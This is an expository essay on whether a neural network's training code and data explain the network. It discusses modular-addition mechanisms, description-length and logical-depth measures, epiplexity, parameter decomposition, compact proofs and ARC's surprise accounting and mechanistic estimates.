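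In *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023), Morwani and colleagues start from a theory of what training favours. A network's *margin* is the smallest amount, over all inputs, by which the right answer's score exceeds the highest score of any wrong answer. Scaling up the output weights would trivially increase the margin, so one has to limit their total size. For some networks and penalties on weight size, it has been proved that long training approaches the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues therefore ask which weights have the largest margin for modular addition, and derive that they are cosine waves.

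Part of the reason is that cosines and sines suit the symmetry of modular addition. If a goes up by one, the answer goes up by one, including at the point where it wraps around. On a circle, going up by one is the same rotation for every number. This isn't a proof, since plenty of networks add correctly without using the symmetry. A proof would have to show that training tends to produce the ones that do.

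He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that Morwani and colleagues' result depends on an unusual penalty on the size of the weights. They instead use ordinary training on a 512-neuron network, simpler than a transformer, that learns addition modulo 23. Every neuron ends up with a single frequency. Its input weights follow a cosine wave with some shift φ, and its output weights follow a wave of the same frequency with shift 2φ.

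It takes only a few lines to see why such neurons add. He and colleagues' theory uses neurons that square their input, so a neuron with frequency k first computes

(cos(wₖa + φ) + cos(wₖb + φ))²

and its output weight for the answer c multiplies this by cos(wₖc + 2φ). A single neuron gives a poor answer, because most of the result depends on its own φ. But if many neurons share the frequency and their shifts are spread evenly around the circle, these errors cancel, and the average is

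cos²(wₖ(a − b)/2) · cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

He and colleagues compare this cancelling to a majority vote. The result is the Pizza's formula with a square in place of the absolute value.

Adding it up over all 56 frequencies available with 113 numbers gives the right answer to 60 + 70, which is 17, a score of 27.75. The answers 7 and 27, which are twice 60 and twice 70 modulo 113, each score about 13.6, and all others score −0.5. He and colleagues therefore describe the network as computing a *flawed* indicator of the right answer, which still picks the correct one.

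He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, and one comes to dominate during training. A frequency's contribution depends on the product of its strengths in the input and output weights, so a frequency that starts stronger also grows faster relative to its size. In a simplified example, if a component of size x grows at the rate x², one that starts at 0.02 reaches 1 after 49 units of time, while one that starts at 0.01 has not even doubled. They prove that the dominant frequency in each neuron is the one that starts out large and with its input and output waves well aligned. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency will dominate.

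For a network like this, one could generate the starting weights from the seed, measure the frequencies in each neuron, and predict which frequency each neuron will end up with, without running any training. This would explain why the network has the frequencies it has, using only the recipe. Lillicrap and Kording's hope that people can understand networks through their training code is most convincing in cases like this.

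The explanation, though, comes from the derivation. Its conclusion is in terms of frequencies, shifts and votes, none of which appear in the training code, and anyone who follows the derivation learns both the mechanism and its origin. With a derived mechanism, someone can even write down a working network by hand instead of training it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) gives a formula for weights made of cosine waves with random shifts, and states that a network with these weights adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

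Researchers had also already found the circles by examining trained networks before theorists looked for assumptions that lead to them. Reasoning from the recipe without knowing the result in advance can go wrong. Neural collapse is a well-known theory of the patterns that trained classifiers form in their last layers. *Beyond Neural Collapse* points out that this theory predicts a network that adds modulo P will spread its answers over P − 1 dimensions, which would be 112 for Nanda and colleagues' task. The studies the paper lists found circles, which need only two dimensions each.

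The theory by He and colleagues doesn't cover the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed. It mostly assumes neurons that square their input, and the main experiments train on every possible sum, which leaves no unseen sums to test generalization. The small networks in those experiments use all 11 available frequencies, while Nanda and colleagues' transformers used three to five out of 56.

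## Is the recipe empty because it has to be run?

He and colleagues worked out from each neuron's starting weights which frequency would come to dominate it, but for most questions about most networks, people have to run the training code to get an answer. This suggests a simple account of why the recipe doesn't explain the network. On this account, a description explains a network only if getting from the description to the network takes little computation, and running the training code takes an enormous amount.

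### What a training run costs

When a network processes a token, it multiplies each weight by a signal and adds the result to a sum, which makes about two operations per weight. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how to change each weight, and this takes about four more. So, leaving out some smaller costs,

operations for training ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

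operations for use ≈ 2 × weights, for each token

Olmo 3 has 7 billion weights and its base model was trained on 6.08 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (6.08 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ operations. Using the model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. With as many operations as training took, the finished model could write 36 billion answers of 500 tokens each.

One AI processor running at a plausible 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 20 years to complete the training run, and a thousand of them would take about a week. A person doing one operation per second would take 8 × 10¹⁵ years, more than half a million times the age of the universe, so nobody can work out the weights from the training code by reasoning through it.

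### Is a slow program a bad explanation?

The computer scientist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called *logical depth*. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes his idea that an object's depth should reflect how much computation it takes to expose its "buried redundancy". Defining depth as the running time of the shortest program that prints the object would make it depend too much on small differences in program length. Suppose the shortest program has 1,000 bits and runs for a million years, while another has 1,003 bits and finishes in a second. The object would count as deep under this definition, even though a program only three bits longer prints it in a second.

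Bennett therefore also considered programs somewhat longer than the shortest one. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2008) gives a version in which the depth of x at significance level b is the shortest time that any program at most b bits longer than the shortest one takes to print x. A string of coin tosses is shallow because its shortest program simply prints it. A long row of ones is shallow too, since a short program prints it quickly. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) contrasts this with the digits of pi, for which every short program must do a fair amount of calculation.

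*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) mentions that depth can also be measured relative to a second string. Relative to the training data, Olmo 3's weights are probably very deep. The training code is short but takes a long time to run, and a program that just prints the stored weights would be fast but far too long to count as a short description. Nobody can be sure the weights are deep, because another short program might produce them much faster.

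According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), Bennett argued that complex objects are those whose most plausible explanations involve long causal processes, so he did not think a long running time made a program a bad explanation. The paper also describes two programs that print the arrangement of electrons and nuclei in a physical structure. One stores all the measured densities and prints them immediately, while the other is much shorter but takes a long time because it calculates them from quantum mechanics. A chemist would hardly consider the stored list a better explanation because it prints faster. So the slowness of the training code can't by itself disqualify it as an explanation.

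### Adding time to length

Someone might still want to count running time against a description. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) remarks that a very short program that runs for a million years isn't very practical, and presents Leonid Levin's measure as a remedy. Levin added the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. In the form that *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) uses,

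Kt(x|y) = the smallest value of |p| + log₂ t

over all programs p that print x from y, where t is the number of steps that p takes.

To see why the logarithm makes sense, suppose someone searches for x by running all programs at once, giving each program of length ℓ a share 2⁻ℓ of the computing time. A program that needs t steps then finishes after about t × 2^ℓ steps in total, and the logarithm of this is ℓ + log₂ t. Adding one bit to the program's length doubles the search time, and so does doubling its running time. Kt is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity.

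But Kt adds only a small penalty for running the recipe. A run of 10²³ steps adds log₂ 10²³ ≈ 76 bits, and Olmo 3's 2.6 × 10²³ operations add 78. If each operation took a million elementary steps, that would add another 20 bits. If we don't count the data, the two descriptions compare as follows.

| Description of Olmo 3's weights | Length in bits | Bits for running time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
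| Training program (assumed 10 MB) and seed | 8 × 10⁷ | 78 | 8 × 10⁷ |
| Plain list of weights | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 37 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |

The recipe is still about 1,400 times shorter. The list would be shorter only if the number of training steps had more than 30 billion digits.

One could give running time more weight. *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* treats Levin's sum as one of a continuum of ways to weigh length against the logarithm of running time. For the recipe's total to exceed the list's, each doubling of the running time would have to add about 2.7 billion bits. It is hard to think of a reason to choose that weight except that it gives the desired result.

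A fixed time limit can rule out a training recipe. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) contrasts Levin's measure with one that counts only the program's length but requires the program to finish within a preset number of steps. If the limit is 10²⁰ steps, Olmo 3's training run takes 2,600 times the limit, while a program that prints the list of weights finishes well within it. However, the limit rules out only recipes with long training runs. Qiu and colleagues point out that a model with billions of weights must be highly compressible if it has trained on only a few examples. The recipe for such a model is short and also runs quickly.

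### Structure that a limited observer can find

Finzi and colleagues defined epiplexity by putting a time limit on the observer of a dataset. Take a random source X, such as the process that generates the dataset, and a limit of T steps. Consider all programs P that can generate samples and calculate the probability of any given sample within the limit. The best of them has the smallest total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

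The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode a sample with the program's probabilities. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, S_T(X). The second term for that program is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to this observer.

Suppose that only three programs are worth considering for some source.

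| Program | Steps needed | Its length | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the data as coin tosses | 10⁶ | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 |
| Uses a list of common patterns | 10⁹ | 5,000 | 800,000 | 805,000 |
| Simulates the process behind the data | 10³⁰ | 300 | 600,000 | 600,300 |

An observer who can run at most 10⁷ steps has to use the first program and finds 100 bits of structure. With 10¹² steps, the second program is best and the epiplexity is 5,000 bits. With 10³⁰ steps, the epiplexity drops to 300 bits, because the simulation makes the list of patterns unnecessary.

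Epiplexity also differs from time-limited Kolmogorov complexity in that it concerns a random source rather than a single string. Suppose a generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. Each string it can produce has a short, fast program that contains the seed, so even Kt is small. But the best program for the source has to work for all seeds, so it can't contain the right one, and without the seed the bits look like coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that for good generators and observers with a reasonable amount of time, the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero.

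Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only trained neural networks. They train networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and choose the one with the smallest total among those whose training and use both fit within the limit. They estimate a network's description length with either the regret of the prequential code or the requential code. Calculating the regret requires only the record of an ordinary training run, but a program of that length might take much longer to run than the training did, because symmetry of information fails when time is limited. The requential code has a known running time, and calculating its length takes about 2.33 times as many operations as normal training, according to Qiu and colleagues. The regret usually gives estimates several times higher, though the two methods mostly ranked datasets similarly in the experiments.

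### Three rules and two ways to write down a chess game

A simple cellular automaton is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value (C) and those of its left and right neighbours (L and R). There are 256 possible rules, so naming one takes 8 bits. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, and estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of results.

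| Rule | A cell becomes 1 if | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | L is 0 | low | low |
| 30 | L differs from (C or R) | low | highest |
| 54 | C differs from (L or R) | high | medium |

Under rule 15, every step shifts the row by one cell and swaps zeros and ones. After 48 steps the swaps cancel out and only the shift remains, which a network learns almost at once. Under rule 30 the networks made no progress, so the results were effectively random for them. Rule 54 has nearly the same formula as rule 30, with L and C exchanged, but it produces patterns that travel along the row and collide. The networks kept improving slowly as they learned more of these patterns. By Kolmogorov complexity, all three sets of results add almost equally little information to the starting rows, because a few lines of code can generate any of them from those rows.

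In another experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the row after 64 steps directly, while others wrote out the row after every fourth step. With little computing time, the direct method gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity grew as computing time increased. Beyond a certain amount of computing time, writing out the intermediate rows gave the shorter one, and the epiplexity dropped abruptly. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly, so they no longer needed the patterns.

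The chess experiment used games from the website Lichess and networks with between 1 million and 160 million weights. One version of the data listed each game's moves and then the final position, and the other put the position first. A short program converts one version into the other, so their Kolmogorov complexity is practically equal. But it is easy to work out the position from the moves and hard to do the reverse. With enough computing time, the networks found both more structure and more randomness in the version with the position first.

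Finzi and colleagues then trained networks of both kinds further on 50,000 examples of new tasks. Both kinds did equally well on chess puzzles. When the networks had to sort positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much, the one that had started from positions was significantly more accurate. High epiplexity seems to have helped here, but Finzi and colleagues caution that it measures the amount of structure, whatever its content, so it doesn't guarantee good results on any particular task.

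### What AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero is the best case for the idea that running a recipe adds something. Its recipe is short, and the rules of chess take up only a few hundred bytes of it. Running it took thousands of hours of processor time in total across many of Google's specialized chips. AlphaZero ended up with tens of millions of weights and knowledge of openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions that surprised chess players.

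Classical theory has no place for this gain. If f is a program and x its input, then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

If x is the rules and f is the training program, the weights can't contain more information than those two short descriptions combined. Under this theory, perfect play contains less information than AlphaZero's play, because a program of a few lines can examine every possible continuation to the end of the game and choose the best move. That program's running time grows exponentially with the size of the board, but K doesn't measure running time.

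Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing time. Such an observer gains nothing from AlphaZero's weights, since it could calculate them, or the perfect move, itself. For an observer with limited time, having the algorithm is different from having the result of running it. The same holds for mathematics. A blog post about the paper, *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, notes that a simple program could try all strings of symbols and list every theorem that the proof checker Lean accepts. Few people would say that mathematics therefore has hardly any structure.

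This criticism of the classical theory is convincing, but the evidence for the replacement is weaker. Finzi and colleagues did not measure epiplexity for AlphaZero. They think epiplexity can probably exceed the length of the program that generated the data by any amount, but they haven't proved it. They prove, assuming that certain functions are hard to invert, that some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the length of the data. For a trillion bits of data, this lower bound is on the order of 40 bits, far less than AlphaZero seems to have learned.

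Epiplexity also depends on what the observer already has. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates market crises. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices, but if it also has the simulator's code, the epiplexity of those prices given the code can collapse. Likewise, by this measure, someone with AlphaZero's recipe and enough computing time to run it has little left to learn from the weights.

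### What wins once time is limited

For Olmo 3, then, one can choose a time limit that rules out the recipe. The shortest description left is the list of 7 billion weights, perhaps slightly compressed. The list is complete, and a computer can use it to calculate any answer at 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at that answer. If the recipe failed to explain the network only because it takes too long to run, the weights should explain it, since a computer can use them right away.

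The limit also doesn't reliably exclude training code. Nanda and colleagues' network for adding modulo 113 has about 227,000 weights and was trained for 40,000 passes through about 3,830 examples of three tokens each. By the formula above, this took about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations, which a graphics card can do within minutes. Olmo 3 uses as many operations to process 45,000 tokens. Any limit that allows people to use Olmo 3 for an afternoon therefore also allows the small network's training run. Its recipe passes the test easily, but nobody could have learned from the recipe alone that the network adds angles.

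The same problem arises in the method for estimating epiplexity. With the requential code, the program whose length Finzi and colleagues count consists of a training procedure and a compact description of the training examples, and running it produces the network. They take the running time into account, but if the observer has enough time, the shortest description available is again a kind of recipe. A looser time limit favours training code and a stricter one favours the bare weights, and neither is an account of the network's parts.

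### Relative to whom?

A defender of the proposal can reply that "too long" must mean too long for the person who wants the explanation. People work things out in their heads or with a pencil, so a computation that only a data centre can do doesn't help them understand. The list of weights also fails this test. At one operation per second, a person would need about 440 years to calculate a single token of Olmo 3's output.

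This version is much better. It explains why a proof can teach something to a person who already knows the axioms, and why reasoners with unlimited time would need no explanations. It also fits the cases where the recipe does help to explain a result. In those cases, scaling laws and the theory of He and colleagues let people answer questions about a network without running the training code.

Most other questions might have no such shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* discusses *computationally irreducible* processes, which roughly means that nobody can predict their outcome much faster than by running them step by step. If training is like this, no one will ever derive a large network's weights from its code much faster than by running the training. But that wouldn't prevent someone from understanding the finished network. Nanda and colleagues found the circles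 by examining the weights, which did not require a shortcut through the 40,000 passes.

Making explanation depend on computing power is a problem because more computing power doesn't seem to bring more understanding. A company with thousands of processors can run a recipe that a student can't, but once both have the weights, the company is no closer than the student to knowing how the network works. Even a person who carried out all 2.6 × 10²³ operations by hand would end up with a list of numbers, and wouldn't necessarily have noticed what any group of operations achieved.

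A strict limit on the work needed to use a description doesn't make it an explanation either. A table of the answers to all 12,769 sums modulo 113 takes about 11 kilobytes, and anyone can find the answer to 60 + 70 in it within seconds. Looking up the trained network's answers this way takes less work than calculating them with five frequencies and all their cosines. Someone who knows about the angles can work out with a pocket calculator why removing frequency 35 brings the wrong answer 25 closer to the right one, but someone with only the table can't, because it doesn't contain any frequencies.

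## Which measures of explanation does the recipe defeat?

The recipe wins if a measure counts only description length and excludes the length of the data. Olmo 3's training program is about 1,400 times shorter than the list of weights, and nobody has a complete account of the network's parts that is as short. Limiting running time did not reliably change this result. Other measures restrict what counts as an explanation, so the recipe may not qualify however short it is.

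### Algorithms that the network has to implement

According to Seiller, a succinct algorithm explains a network only if the network implements it. He draws programs and algorithms as graphs, with arrows leading from one stage of a computation to the next. Each arrow in a program is labelled with a basic instruction of some machine, while each arrow in an algorithm is labelled with a larger operation, such as taking a remainder. A program implements an algorithm if one can choose a small program for each of the algorithm's operations and build the whole program by replacing the arrows with these small programs, which Seiller calls *glueing*.

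His example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves a remainder of 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. Another version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. A program that subtracts implements both versions, because repeated subtraction is one way to get a remainder, but a program that uses long division implements only the first.

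The recipe doesn't qualify, because the training code's arrows represent operations such as "read the next example" and "change the weights a little", which the finished network never performs.

Only Seiller's requirement of glueing excludes the recipe. His link to Kolmogorov complexity doesn't, because it requires just a fixed procedure for turning the algorithm into the program, and training is also a fixed procedure, which turns a short file of settings into a network. His theorem that few long programs have succinct algorithms applies equally to glueing and training, because it relies on there being few short descriptions.

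That requirement has a loophole, because Seiller doesn't limit which operations an algorithm may use. Someone could define a single operation, "do what Olmo 3 does", and draw a graph with one arrow. Olmo 3 implements this algorithm, which is as short as an algorithm can be and explains nothing. Preventing this requires fixing the permitted operations in advance.

In another respect, the requirement is too strict, because it allows no error. Nanda and colleagues' formulas didn't fit 79 of the 512 middle neurons well in the network that adds modulo 113, so that network doesn't exactly implement the addition of angles. Seiller leaves approximate implementation for future work.

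### Components that add up to the weights

One can also require an explanation to consist of pieces of the network itself. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split the weights into components, each of which is a list of numbers as long as θ:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

They call this requirement *faithfulness*. They also want each input to need as few components as possible (*minimality*), and each component to be as simple as possible (*simplicity*).

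Suppose a tiny network multiplies one input by 2 and another by 3, so its weights are (2, 3). The components (2, 0) and (0, 3) add up to these weights, and one can ignore the second component whenever the second input is zero. Two copies of (1, 1.5) also add up to (2, 3), but then both copies are necessary for almost every pair of inputs.

In a large network, a fact such as "the sky is blue" might involve many neurons in several layers, but Braun and colleagues expect a single component to hold it. Removing that component should change only the answers that depend on the fact. To find components, they estimate how much each one matters for a given output, keep only the most important, and adjust these until together they reproduce the output. In some experiments they also matched the network's internal signals, because the components could otherwise produce the right output by a different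 computation.

Braun and colleagues start from the principle that the shortest description is best, and they try to minimize the description length of the components that the network uses for each input. They reject a neuron-by-neuron description because, though accurate, it is needlessly long. Their components must be lists of numbers that add up to the network's weights, so the recipe, which is a program and a dataset, isn't a candidate.

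The training *history* nearly is one. Every update adds some list of numbers to the weights, so

θ = θ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

where θ₀ stands for the starting weights and Δₜ for the change at update t. Apart from rounding, this decomposition is perfectly faithful. But it fails badly on minimality. Olmo 3 had some 1.4 million updates in its main stage of training, and nobody would expect its starting weights plus a handful of them to produce sensible text. So faithfulness excludes the training code and data, but it takes minimality to exclude a complete record of what they did.

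Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One had to represent more features than it had neurons, and the method found one component for each feature. They report that scaling the method to realistic networks remains difficult.

### Proofs of accuracy

An explanation could prove something about the network instead of describing it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which ARC supported, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues do this for a small transformer whose task is to output the largest of several whole numbers. They constructed several proofs that its accuracy is at least some percentage.

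The proofs differ in length and in how close the guaranteed accuracy is to the true accuracy. The brute-force proof runs the network on every possible input. For inputs of four numbers from 1 to 64, that would take 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million runs and give the exact accuracy. The shortest proof takes one line and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%. Proofs that use the network's structure fall in between. A better understanding of the structure gives a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a higher guarantee from a proof of the same length.

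The recipe alone guarantees only that accuracy is at least 0%. A proof that starts from the training code would have to run the training to get the weights, which is where all the other proofs start. A low loss on the training examples doesn't help, because it places no limit on what the network does with other inputs. The exception is a network trained on every possible input, as in He and colleagues' main experiments with modular addition. For that network, checking all the training examples after the last update is the same as the brute-force proof.

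ARC admires these proofs but doubts that they can work for large networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts might interact, including by accident. For example, in an image network, researchers found a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. Any proof about the later neuron would have to consider that another neuron might cancel the signal. A shorter proof can rule out fewer such possibilities and must allow for the worst case in the rest, so its guarantee is weaker.

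ARC therefore works on *heuristic explanations*, which assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation. People reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of pi's digits are zeros but would revise the estimate if someone found a pattern. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024), Gabriel Wu tries this on the network that finds the largest number. He estimates the average probability that it gives to the right answer, over all inputs without repeated numbers. According to ARC, his estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds did, because he approximated the errors instead of assuming the worst case.

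### Counting coincidences in a circuit

A heuristic explanation proves nothing, so one can't judge it by the length of a proof. ARC uses *surprise accounting* instead:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The surprise of the explanation counts the facts that happened to fit, and a fact with an even chance of fitting adds one bit. The surprise given the explanation is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that someone who knows the explanation would assign to the phenomenon.

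ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top and bottom halves each combine the same eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate joins the halves. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for all 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
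|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely, so each of the 256 TRUE outputs takes 1 bit to specify. An OR gate outputs TRUE in three cases out of four, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces this to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits per output.

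Comparing each connection in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half reveals the pattern of NOT gates. There are 15 such pairs, counting the two connections to the final gate. In each of the eight pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT. In each of the other seven, both have one or neither does. Noticing this takes 15 bits. The paired signals therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the AND and OR gates are random, this correlation halves at every layer and is −0.125 at the final gate. The chance that both signals there are FALSE drops from 25% to 21.9%, which saves 15.08 bits, so the net saving so far is only 0.08 bits.

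The last pattern is that wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. By De Morgan's laws,

NOT (a AND b) = (NOT a) OR (NOT b)

so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. A statement or its opposite is always true, and no surprise remains.

By the same count, explaining a circuit of this kind with n inputs takes 3n − 1 bits, while listing its outputs without an explanation takes 2ⁿ bits. With two inputs, the explanation takes 5 bits and the list takes 4, so the explanation isn't worth having. With twenty inputs, the explanation takes 59 bits and the list takes about a million.

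Surprise accounting resembles the minimum description length principle, which selects the model that gives the shortest description of some data. Jacob Hilton of ARC says that the two apply to different problems. If the data are the 256 inputs, each with the output TRUE, the shortest model ignores its input and always outputs TRUE. But that model is a different circuit, and it doesn't explain why the original one behaves as it does. Surprise accounting keeps the original circuit and compares explanations of it.

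The number of bits also depends on prior expectations. The figure of 23 assumes that AND and OR were equally likely at every gate. Hilton concedes that explanations may start from other assumptions, even subjective ones, and that the accounting is often still ambiguous or informal.

### Two histories of one circuit

ARC also explains how the circuit was made. Its designer chose the gates of the top half at random, copied that half, negated the copy by De Morgan's laws, and joined the two halves with an OR. Anyone who knows this can tell why the output is always TRUE without inspecting the gates. This explanation is historical, but it also serves as a mechanistic one because it describes the structure that causes this result.

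A program could also have found this circuit by drawing random circuits of the same shape from a seed, testing each on all 256 inputs, and keeping the first that always outputs TRUE. A random circuit has the patterns in the table with a probability of 2⁻²³, so the program would need at most about 8 million attempts on average. This recipe is complete, short and quick to run, but someone who knew it would still have to study the gates to find out that one half of the circuit negates the other.

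Training a network until the loss is low is much more like this search than the designer's construction. The training code specifies the examples, the loss and the step size, but usually not the structure that makes the finished network accurate.

Surprise accounting alone may not exclude a recipe that tests every possible input. Given the search, the output TRUE doesn't seem surprising at all, because the program would have discarded any circuit that output FALSE. But most training runs test only a small part of the possible inputs, and success on the rest is still surprising unless one assumes that they resemble the tested ones.

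The search provides a standard for judging explanations, though it does not itself explain the circuit. Picking one circuit out of 2²³ takes 23 bits of selection, exactly as many as the best explanation. ARC argues that when the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. Training plays the same role for a neural network, so ARC says the network is *fully understood* when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the weights.

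### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

For a trained network, ARC wants a *mechanistic estimate* of its loss or accuracy, a figure that one deduces from the network's structure instead of inferring it from sampled runs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference. Suppose a network reads n bits, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. The mechanistic estimate is only 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the analysis gives a reason why the other inputs should behave like these 100. (If the output really is always 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimate can't assume it without having the explanation.)

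This rule excludes the usual argument from the recipe, that a network will be accurate because it did well in training. Anyone who argues this way assumes that new inputs will resemble the training inputs.

ARC applied the idea to its AlgZoo networks in January 2026. The smallest it discusses has two neurons and ten weights. It reads two numbers and must give the position of the second largest, which is simply the smaller one. It errs about once in 13,000 attempts. Its analysis led ARC to an even simpler version, built by hand, that makes no errors. After reading x₀ and then x₁, the two neurons in this version hold

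max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁)

At most one of the two neurons is above zero, and it shows which input is smaller. With the inputs 5 and 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2, so the second input is smaller.

The trained network does nearly the same, but its weights are less neat. The possible pairs of inputs fall into six regions, and in each the difference between the network's two output scores has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive a₀ and a₁. In four regions, it is enough to know which of a₀ and a₁ is larger. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they are equal to within about 1 part in 2¹¹. ARC adds up the surprise as follows.

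| Fact that the explanation relies on | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights, and whether each of four weights is above or below 1 in size | 14 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| Near equality of a₀ and a₁, in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The explanation predicts an error rate of about 1 in 13,000 (2π × 2¹¹), very close to the measured rate, so almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimization behind the network and counts the network as fully understood. Listing the weights takes only 320 bits, so for this network the recipe would do worse than the list even on plain description length.

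The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every region one by one would take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries between regions. ARC considers this network more or less fully understood, though with less confidence than the previous one, and again built a better one by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

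The network with 16 neurons and 432 weights reads ten numbers one at a time and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so checking regions is no longer practical. The features that ARC identified in five of the neurons, such as the running maximum, led to a design that works. A handmade network with 22 neurons tracks ten maxima, each leaving out a different input, and is right 99% of the time. But ARC couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in this design. It also had no way to handle the errors in its approximations, so it couldn't use what it knew to estimate the trained network's accuracy well.

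Since then, one analyst has found that the signals of four neurons closely follow a combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. Another found that the network's internal state moves along a spiral that keeps track of position, and that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces accuracy. These descriptions came partly from watching the network run, but for a mechanistic estimate, ARC wants the same relations deduced from the weights.

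### Competing with sampling

Full understanding proved very demanding, and ARC now focuses on an easier standard, which requires a mechanistic estimate to be at least as precise as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For the 432-weight network, 10,000 sampled runs take about 60 million operations and estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. ARC would consider a mechanistic estimate that matches sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

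ARC believes that this is possible for every kind of network if the estimator also receives a suitable explanation of that network. It calls this belief the *matching sampling principle*. The first version of the principle had a flaw, because the explanation could just state the answer. For example, "95.3%" would be short and accurate but useless as an explanation of the network's accuracy. ARC now requires one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

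The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate the average output of networks with random weights over random inputs. For a single neuron that replaces negative inputs with zero, and whose input follows a standard bell curve, the average output can be calculated without samples and is exactly 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, they calculate layer by layer the neurons' averages, how pairs of neurons vary together, and, for greater precision, relations among three or four neurons.

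For networks 256 neurons wide, the best methods beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling. The methods were especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events, with errors of less than 30% for events so rare that sampling with the same computation would usually have missed them.

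Knowing how the weights were produced helps here. Independent random weights keep the relations among many neurons small, so Wu and colleagues can ignore most of them. The one-line recipe "draw the weights independently from a bell curve" justifies this step in the explanation, even without the seed. Training destroys this independence, and knowing that a network was trained isn't enough to identify which relations have become important. Wu and colleagues expect that estimators for trained networks will need a record of the training run.

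ARC hopes to produce that record with a second program that runs alongside training and builds up an explanation as the weights change. This program could take about as long as the training itself. ARC's reason for not waiting until training ends comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing practical beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless, but someone who had watched the structure form might still know it.

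The same overview of ARC's research suggests that a useful explanation of AlphaZero might be a series of programs, starting with its short recipe, each longer but faster than the one before. ARC calls its thinking on the subject half-baked and says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

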